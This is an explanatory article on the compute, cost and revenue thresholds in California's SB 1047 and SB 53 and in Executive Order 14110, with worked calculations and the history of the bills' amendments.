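# Compute, cost and revenue thresholds in Scott Wiener's SB 1047 and SB 53

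## The two bills and the executive order they drew on

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are California bills on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Each bill uses numerical thresholds so that it applies to only a few AI developers. Both set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for the computation used to make a model. SB 1047 combined that threshold with one for the cost of the computation, and SB 53 combines it with one for the developer's revenue. The 10^26 figure came from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023.

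Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The State Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, according to the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting among other things to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. The Senate gave it final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

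SB 1047 would have required the developer of a "covered model", its term for a model above its limits, to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents. The developer would also have had to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of "frontier models" to publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Larger developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

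### Operations, training compute and fine-tuning

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To set the weights, a process called training, the computer runs the model on some data, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. This is all arithmetic, and each basic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, is an operation. Both bills measure compute in "integer or floating-point operations", meaning arithmetic on whole numbers and on numbers with a fractional part. The usual abbreviation is FLOP.

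Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. In this comparison, a chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) give an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations in a week would take about 530,000 of these chips.

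Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a more realistic conversion for a newer chip, Nvidia's H100. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, took a rated speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second and assumed that a training run achieves 40 percent of it:

- One chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour.
- Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 34.7 million chip-hours.
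- At $2 per chip-hour, Clark's assumed price for a bulk customer, the computation costs about $69 million.

A developer with 10,000 such chips would need about 145 days. The rated speed is for a low-precision number format, and using a format that runs at half the speed would double the time and cost.

Some news coverage has confused the total number of operations with the number per second. One version of a September 2024 Associated Press explainer, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the limit as 10^26 operations "per second". The version that Tulane's Murphy Institute carries under the same title correctly omits those two words. The error is large, because a computer that fast would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in one second.

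Developers usually keep training a model after the first long run, called pre-training. This later training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights using, for instance, legal documents or examples of good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They advised counting only pre-training, since fine-tuning adds little to the total and other companies often do it later, many times over. Wiener's bills depart from that advice. SB 1047 had separate limits for fine-tuned models, and SB 53 adds a developer's later training to the total.

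### Why lawmakers count computation

A legislature that wants precautions in place before a dangerous model exists needs something it can measure beforehand, and training compute can serve as a proxy for what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute, data and the number of parameters grow together. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, where early models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic and scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Compute therefore predicts a model's overall strength reasonably well, but not which particular abilities it will have. This is a reason to test large models, but only weak grounds for presuming that any one of them is dangerous.

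Developers can also estimate the total before training, because they choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments), and then by six. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, applies this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result is roughly 4 × 10^25, less than half of the limit in the two bills. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of that size. Heim and Koessler add that outside parties, such as the company renting out the chips, can check compute use without seeing a developer's secrets.

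### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. The order contained the first compute threshold to take effect. Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require two kinds of report.

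The executive order called for reports from two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could also pose serious risks to security or public health. The companies had to describe their training activities and plans, the measures protecting the training process and the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, who had to report its location and computing power.

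Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definitions regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data (DNA or proteins, for example) with more than 10^23 operations;
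- any cluster of machines in a single datacenter, connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The cluster limit is a rate, while the model limits are totals. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that limit would reach the biological limit in about seventeen minutes and 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. By Clark's figures for the H100, such a cluster would have about 50,000 chips.

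The 10^26 figure also appears in section 4.2(c), which covers foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Until the Secretary of Commerce decided which models had that potential, the order again set a temporary test, which a model met if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described.

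### Why 10^26, and whether any model had reached it

The order did not include a derivation of the 10^26 threshold. Osogami notes that Markus Anderljung and colleagues had already recommended that number as a way to identify sufficiently dangerous frontier models. The closest thing to an official explanation is in Henshall's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (TIME, 2023), in which an administration official said the threshold was meant to exclude every model that existed at the time. The research organization Epoch AI estimated then that OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable public model, had used a fifth of that amount of compute, and that the compute used to train AI models was doubling every six months. At that pace, a fivefold gap closes in about fourteen months. The threshold was therefore set relative to the largest models of 2023, a little above them, and nobody had measured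 a danger that begins at 10^26.

Wiener gave a similar reason in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 for its April 2024 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). He said the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations. In his view, safety tests suggested that these models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, so it was prudent to start testing once developers moved past 10^26. The analysis also confirms that the bill used the same threshold as Biden's order.

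No known model crossed the order's 10^26 threshold while the order was in force. Heim and Koessler found none officially reported above it by July 2024, but they did find one biology model estimated to exceed the lower limit of 10^23. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported no known model above 10^26 in February 2025. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two public models estimated to be above it. By May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are outside estimates, and developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so the true number may well be higher.

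President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he took office in January 2025, ending the federal reporting duties. The later federal order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, instead has the National Security Agency and other agencies develop a classified test of a model's abilities in cyberattack and defense, according to Just Security. The agencies also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". CSIS says the framework for covered models is voluntary. The 10^26 figure from the 2023 order remains in use mainly in the states, where CSIS describes it as the reference point for most bills on frontier AI.

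### What the bills kept and what they dropped

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, and a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Lower limit for biological models | More than 10^23 operations | None | None |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | At least 10^20 operations per second | No cluster limit |
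| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 100 gigabits per second | No cluster limit |
| Machines in a single datacenter | Required | Not required | No cluster limit |
| Who could change the compute limit | Secretary of Commerce | A state agency, from 2027 | The Legislature |

SB 1047 repeated the order's cluster definition almost word for word but left out the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter, so machines in several buildings would have counted as one cluster if fast enough links joined them. The order required cluster owners to report what they had, and its planned rules on cloud customers concerned foreigners. SB 1047 would have made cluster operators check any customer, American or foreign, who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether the customer meant to train one. SB 53 places no duties on cluster operators.

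Neither bill kept the executive order's lower compute threshold for biological models, even though both list biological weapons among the harms they address. A model trained on protein sequences with 10^24 operations would have been reportable under the order, but its training compute is only one hundredth of the threshold in either bill. The biological threshold was also the only one of the order's two model thresholds that any known model was thought to have passed by mid-2024.

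Both bills kept the order's 10^26 threshold but attached new consequences to crossing it. The order required companies above the threshold to report information to the federal government. SB 1047 would have required companies that also exceeded its cost threshold to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. Some of these duties would have applied before training began, and the state Attorney General could have sued. SB 53 is closer to the order because it mostly requires developers to publish and report information, but a large developer that breaks its own published framework also faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

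Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold works best as a first filter. A regulator uses it to identify which models to examine, and tests of those models then determine which safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided a regulator can later lift any that prove unnecessary. The executive order fits this approach well, and SB 53 mostly does. SB 1047 fits it less well because the size and cost of a training run triggered its shutdown and security duties before there was a model to test.

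The compute threshold also became harder to change. The executive order set a placeholder that the Secretary of Commerce could replace. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new threshold by regulation from 2027. SB 53 puts 10^26 in the statute, so changing it takes a new law. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

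## SB 1047's tests for covered models and their fine-tuned versions

SB 1047 would have placed its main duties on developers of covered models. A developer could create a covered model by training a new model, or by fine-tuning an existing covered model so heavily that the result counted as a new one. Each method had a compute threshold and a cost threshold, and a model had to meet both.

### The definitions in the final text

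In the version that the California Legislature sent to Newsom, a newly trained model was a covered model if:

- its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; and
- that computing power cost more than $100 million, by the developer's reasonable assessment, at average cloud prices when training began.

A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if:

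- the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations; and
- that computing power cost more than $10 million, worked out in the same way at the start of fine-tuning.

Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), asked in a16z's *SB 1047* whether the cost of training included data, researchers' salaries and earlier training runs. The bill counted only the cost of computing power, which excluded data and salaries. It did not define which computation counted as training a given model, so it is less clear whether earlier runs were included.

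The bill valued training compute at market prices, even if a developer owned its chips or had negotiated a discount. It used prices at the start of training, so a later fall in prices would not have released a model from the bill. The largest civil penalties also depended on market prices. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the market cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

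Most changes that people make to a model are far too small to produce a new covered model. The bill called the results "covered model derivatives". The term took in unmodified copies, copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. (This last clause also had a cost condition, which causes a problem described below.)

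The distinction decided who was responsible for a fine-tuned model. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a covered model and a second company fine-tunes them. If the fine-tuning stayed below the limits, the second company was not a "developer" and had no duties. The first company had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives caused critical harm, though it only had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled. If the fine-tuning passed both limits, the second company became the developer of a new covered model and needed its own safety protocol, shutdown capability and auditor.

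### How the definitions changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from its introduction on 7 February to the final text. The thresholds changed as follows:

| Version | Test for a new model | Fine-tuning needed before the result stopped being a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions | More than 10^26 operations, or similar capability | No amount was enough |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations, and a cost above $100 million | More than 25 percent of the original training compute |
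| Later in June | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, and a cost above $10 million |

According to the law firm Benesch, the bill as introduced was aimed at models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that by April Wiener had agreed to delete the year, which earlier redrafting had left in by mistake. The definition also included any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform similarly on common benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. An equally capable model built with a tenth of the computation would therefore still have been covered.

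Start-ups and their investors feared that the bill would apply to them. Wiener announced the cost threshold at a public meeting. He said there that he wanted the bill to be "light touch", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The 5 June amendment added the $100 million condition and removed the alternative test based on capability.

The same amendment addressed a complaint from developers who publish their models' weights. Under the earlier text, a modified copy remained a derivative no matter how much further training it received. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, had seen this as the bill's biggest problem, because a company that released its weights might have been responsible for an essentially different model that someone else built from them. The 25 percent rule fixed this by limiting how much fine-tuning a model could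 receive and still count as a derivative. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25. The original developer had to give fine-tuners enough information to calculate their limit.

Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed the fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. The two rules give the same result for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For larger models the fixed limit is lower, so responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner with less fine-tuning compute. Fine-tuners also would no longer have needed to know how much compute the original developer had used.

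The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning on that scale. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training. The committee responded by letting a state body revise the limit as evidence came in. It also closed a loophole in the earlier text, which exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that someone else own them, so a developer could have copied its own model onto different machines and called the copy a derivative.

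The June versions had no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to this in a letter on 2 August to Wiener, who added the $10 million minimum later that month. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than the minimum on fine-tuning a covered model would have no obligations, and that no agency could alter the figure.

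Calvin described a further change for people who build on published models, since they may not know how much fine-tuning a model has already had. A person would become a developer only if they did the full amount of fine-tuning themselves. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting a run between them to stay under the limit. The final text also helped prevent this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

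Andreessen Horowitz's letter was right about the missing minimum, but the firm was wrong to argue that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version of 3 July that the firm was criticizing, already limited "developer" to someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough compute. The firm also cited three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the bill would soon reach many companies, but that threshold applied only to the compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, not to a model's total training compute.

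### The argument over the cost threshold

Wiener argued that the cost threshold limited the bill to a few large companies. In a public letter of July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the amendment came from his commitment to avoid covering start-ups by accident. The sponsors made the same argument on their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, saying that the vast majority of start-ups would fall outside the bill. When the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* described the covered systems simply as those costing over $100 million to train.

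A dollar threshold is easier for a founder to understand than 10^26 operations, and unlike a compute threshold, it would still exempt small spenders if computing became much cheaper. A university that could run 10^26 operations for less than $100 million would be exempt. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, made this point about academics in his *Guide to SB 1047*, writing that they would have to spend $100 million on training, or $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model, before the bill applied to them.

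Andreessen Horowitz replied that even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it said that many of them, including several it had invested in, had raised well over that amount. But the bill would have applied only to companies that spent that much on the computation for one model, and a company can raise $100 million without doing so. The bill had no exemption based on a company's age or size, so it would have covered any start-up that did spend that much.

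Mowshowitz nonetheless thought that joining the two thresholds with "and" had badly weakened the bill. "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead," he wrote after the June amendment. He reasoned that the price of computation keeps falling, so $100 million buys more operations each year. Once it buys more than 10^26, a developer can pass the compute threshold for less than $100 million and remain exempt. Developers also learn to get better models from the same number of operations, so exempt models would grow stronger for both reasons. Under the earlier capability test, the bill would instead have covered more models as techniques improved.

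He also argued that this might matter little because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, so any exempt model would be weaker than others that had already gone through safety testing. This defense is good if the purpose is to examine each year's most advanced models, but poor if a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous however little it cost to train.

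In the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024), opponents of the bill also objected that falling prices made the threshold unfair to competitors. They complained that a company whose model crossed it would be regulated permanently, while a rival could avoid regulation by training a model six months later at lower prices. They added that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state, and that regulators would have a reason to go through companies' finances to check it.

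### What 10^26 operations cost

A developer could estimate the cost of a training run with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is in operations per second, utilization is the fraction of that speed that the training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Nvidia's H100 has a rated speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 percent utilization:

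- One chip performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations per hour.
- 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, they cost about $140 million.
- The cost falls to $100 million at a price of about $1.42 per chip-hour.

Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations was half as high because he used the chip's speed in a lower-precision, 8-bit format. On his figures, a run of that size would already have been exempt in 2024, and a developer would have needed about 1.44 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. Mowshowitz reported that Clark's estimate rose to $110 million for the older A100 chip. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, a figure between these estimates.

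If two developers had trained models with the same number of operations but used different chips or number formats, the bill could therefore have covered only one of the models. The bill also did not specify which market price to average, and the price of renting a few chips by the hour can be very different from the price of reserving thousands for a year. These choices could have decided whether the bill applied to a training run that cost close to the threshold, though not to one that cost $500 million. The developer would have made the first assessment.

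### Some example cases

The following cases use the 16-bit H100 figures above, with a price of $2 per chip-hour unless the table gives another.

| Case | Cost of the compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 2 × 10^26 operations | $281 million | Covered model |
| New model, 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at $1 per chip-hour | $84 million | Not covered, because it cost too little |
| New model, 8 × 10^25 operations | $112 million | Not covered, because it used too little compute |
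| Covered model fine-tuned with 10^25 operations | $14 million | Derivative; the original developer remains responsible |
| Covered model fine-tuned with 4 × 10^25 operations | $56 million | New covered model; the fine-tuner becomes its developer |
| Covered model fine-tuned for $1 million, about 7 × 10^23 operations | $1 million | Intended as a derivative, but apparently outside the definition |

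The last case exposes what looks like a drafting error. A $1 million run is far too small to create a new covered model, so the result ought to be a derivative. But the clause on fine-tuned derivatives described a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million, which excludes the cheaper run. Under a literal reading, the original developer would have been responsible for a derivative that cost $14 million to make, but not for one that cost $1 million.

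The error seems to date from August. The 3 July version had no dollar amount for fine-tuning in either definition, and the August amendments added nearly the same words to both. The wording sets a minimum for becoming a developer in the definition of a covered model, as Wiener intended, but in the definition of a derivative it excludes the small fine-tuning runs that the clause was supposed to include.

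The sponsors clearly meant to include them. Their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, and Mowshowitz's guide assigns fine-tuned models costing less than $10 million to the original developer. Neither mentions the gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California legislature passes bills regulating AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, repeats the clause with its $10 million condition without noting the consequence.

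The mistake might not have mattered much in court. The bill required judges to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer's safety protocol also had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. If someone caused a disaster with a cheaply altered copy, the Attorney General could still have argued that the original covered model "materially enabled" the harm.

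### The power to update the thresholds

The bill directed California's Government Operations Agency to issue new compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, one for training and one for fine-tuning. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force until it acted. The agency had to set the new thresholds to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, in line with technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. It also had to consider the compute used for covered models already identified as likely to cause such harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers.

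A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve any change before it took effect. The governor would appoint five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would appoint the other four.

The agency could not change the dollar amounts. From 2026 the amounts in the definition of a covered model would rise each year with California's consumer price index, and any other change needed a new law. The Assembly committee presented this as a reassurance to companies worried that a regulator would expand its reach.

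It also limited what the agency could achieve with the compute threshold. Since a model had to pass both tests, the number of operations that really mattered was the larger of the official threshold and the amount of computation that $100 million would buy. With an official threshold of 10^26 and the H100 figures above, that gives:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Threshold in practice |
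|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.42 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

Suppose that the price is $1 and the agency halves the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations now meets the compute test, but it remains exempt because its training cost only $56 million. The change brings no additional models under the law. Raising the threshold to 1.3 × 10^26 would have no effect either, but raising it to 2 × 10^26 would exempt models trained with between 1.4 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

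Even at $2 per H100 hour, the agency could have lowered the threshold only to about 7 × 10^25 operations before the $100 million cost test became the stricter limit. It could not in practice have matched the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10^25 operations, because a run of that size would cost $100 million only if an hour on an H100 cost more than $14.

Mowshowitz concluded that the agency could make the bill cover fewer models but not more. He was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, and he presumed that 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million. The second forecast requires a much larger fall in price. On the H100 figures, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the price would have to fall to about 47 cents for them to cost $10 million. So the agency would probably have kept some real control over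 the fine-tuning threshold for longer.

The Assembly committee had given two reasons for wanting a power to update the threshold. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, so the threshold should be lowered. Or models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless while developers moved on to 10^28 or 10^29, so it should be raised. The agency could have raised the threshold by regulation, but the first situation would have required the Legislature to lower the $100 million figure. The committee acknowledged that falling prices might make such a law necessary.

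## SB 53's two tiers of developer

SB 53 has no cost threshold. A company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model has a few basic duties, and several more if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

### The definitions and the duties

The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, contains four definitions that build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
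- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A frontier developer is a person (in law, this includes a company) who has trained a frontier model or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

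An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. The first definition probably excludes a model trained only on protein sequences, however much computation its training used, because its data are too narrow.

| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
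| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
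| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for safety complaints | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Most of the requirements apply only to companies that pass both thresholds, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. They describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers, but the enacted text applies it to every frontier developer.

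A frontier developer below the revenue threshold would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for never publishing its basic report (see the last row of the table). Its employees could still sue if it retaliated against them.

The whistleblower rules also cover more models than the rest of the law. They refer to foundation models, so a safety employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The employer must still be a frontier developer, so the rules do not protect staff at a company that has trained only smaller models.

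### From the cost of a model to the revenue of a company

SB 53 replaced SB 1047's threshold for the estimated cost of each training run with one for the company's annual revenue, so falling chip prices cannot take a model out of the law's scope. The $500 million revenue threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so its real value will slowly fall.

Wiener also dropped the category of covered model derivatives, which had made the original developer responsible for lightly fine-tuned copies of its model. SB 53's duties mostly concern a developer's own frontier models. Three business groups asked for an explicit statement that the duties do not cover models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the final text does not contain one.

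The revenue test was a late addition to SB 53. On 9 July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding the bill into a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies". At that point the bill defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.

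A week later Wiener agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the reasons in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The committee cited the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Their June report had advised that training compute, if lawmakers used it at all, might work best as an easy first filter. The committee wanted a second test so that the bill would not burden smaller start-ups. It took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published earlier that month.

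By 2 September the figure was $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, still gave protecting start-ups as the reason. It also included an objection by the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The bill did not contain one by then, so the association had apparently written about an earlier draft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis explained the increase more frankly, as one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

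Under the July amendments, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties, however much compute it used. The amendments of 5 September widened the bill by creating the lower tier, which gave such developers some basic duties. They also narrowed it by limiting most of the duties to frontier models, whereas earlier versions had applied to a large developer's foundation models generally.

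### Arguments over the revenue test

Wiener defended the new figure at a hearing on 11 September (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). He said "we don't want to place the same obligations on startups" as on companies like Google, Meta or OpenAI. He thought that only a limited number of laboratories could afford to train with 10^26 operations, and that startups lacked the resources of large companies. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, worried that dangerous actors with less than $500 million would be "under the radar". Wiener replied that smaller developers would still have some obligations, and that no law can stop everyone who decides to ignore it. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

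The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to any test based on a developer's size. In a joint letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, they argued that the bill should focus on the risk of the model, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. They also quoted the governor's working group, which had advised against general developer-level thresholds because they could miss small companies with influential models and include huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

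DeepSeek is a poor example for this argument. In October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that its latest models were below the compute threshold, so SB 53 would not have covered them even without a revenue test. The working group's concern about companies in other industries is also weaker for SB 53. The law uses revenue only to sort developers that have already passed the compute test, so high revenue alone would not bring a bank or an airline under it.

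Suppose a start-up with rich investors and few customers trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has $50 million in yearly revenue. Under SB 53, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about the model and report safety incidents, but it does not need a framework for catastrophic risk. On the H100 figures used above for SB 1047, at $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $420 million, more than eight times the company's yearly revenue. SB 1047 would have imposed its full set of duties on the company.

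This case is a problem for Wiener's argument about resources, because money from investors is not revenue, yet a company that can raise $420 million for one training run can probably afford to write a safety framework. The lower tier may consist mostly of companies like this, since few others could pay for the computation. The rule on affiliates helps when a large company controls the laboratory, because the large company's revenue then counts toward the $500 million. The revenue of an investor without control does not count, but SB 53 does not define control.

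The use of the preceding year's revenue also delays the stricter duties for a company that is growing quickly. Take a frontier developer that earned $300 million in 2026, passes $500 million in July 2027 and finishes that year with $900 million:

- Throughout 2027 it is in the lower tier, because its revenue for 2026 was below the threshold.
- On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer, and the law gives it no grace period to prepare a framework.
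- It stays in the upper tier for all of 2028, even if its revenue collapses that year.

The company could release several frontier models in the second half of 2027 without publishing a risk assessment for any of them. But it knows at the start of each year which duties apply. An acquisition might shorten the delay, since a new parent's revenue for the preceding year would apparently count immediately.

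### Adding up training compute

SB 53 counts the operations in a model's original training run plus those in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that achieve a goal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative compute.

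A developer can therefore pass the threshold gradually. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning for a second version and another 2 × 10^25 for a third. The total is 9 × 10^25 for the second version and 1.1 × 10^26 for the third. The third version is a frontier model, although no single training run reached 10^26 operations.

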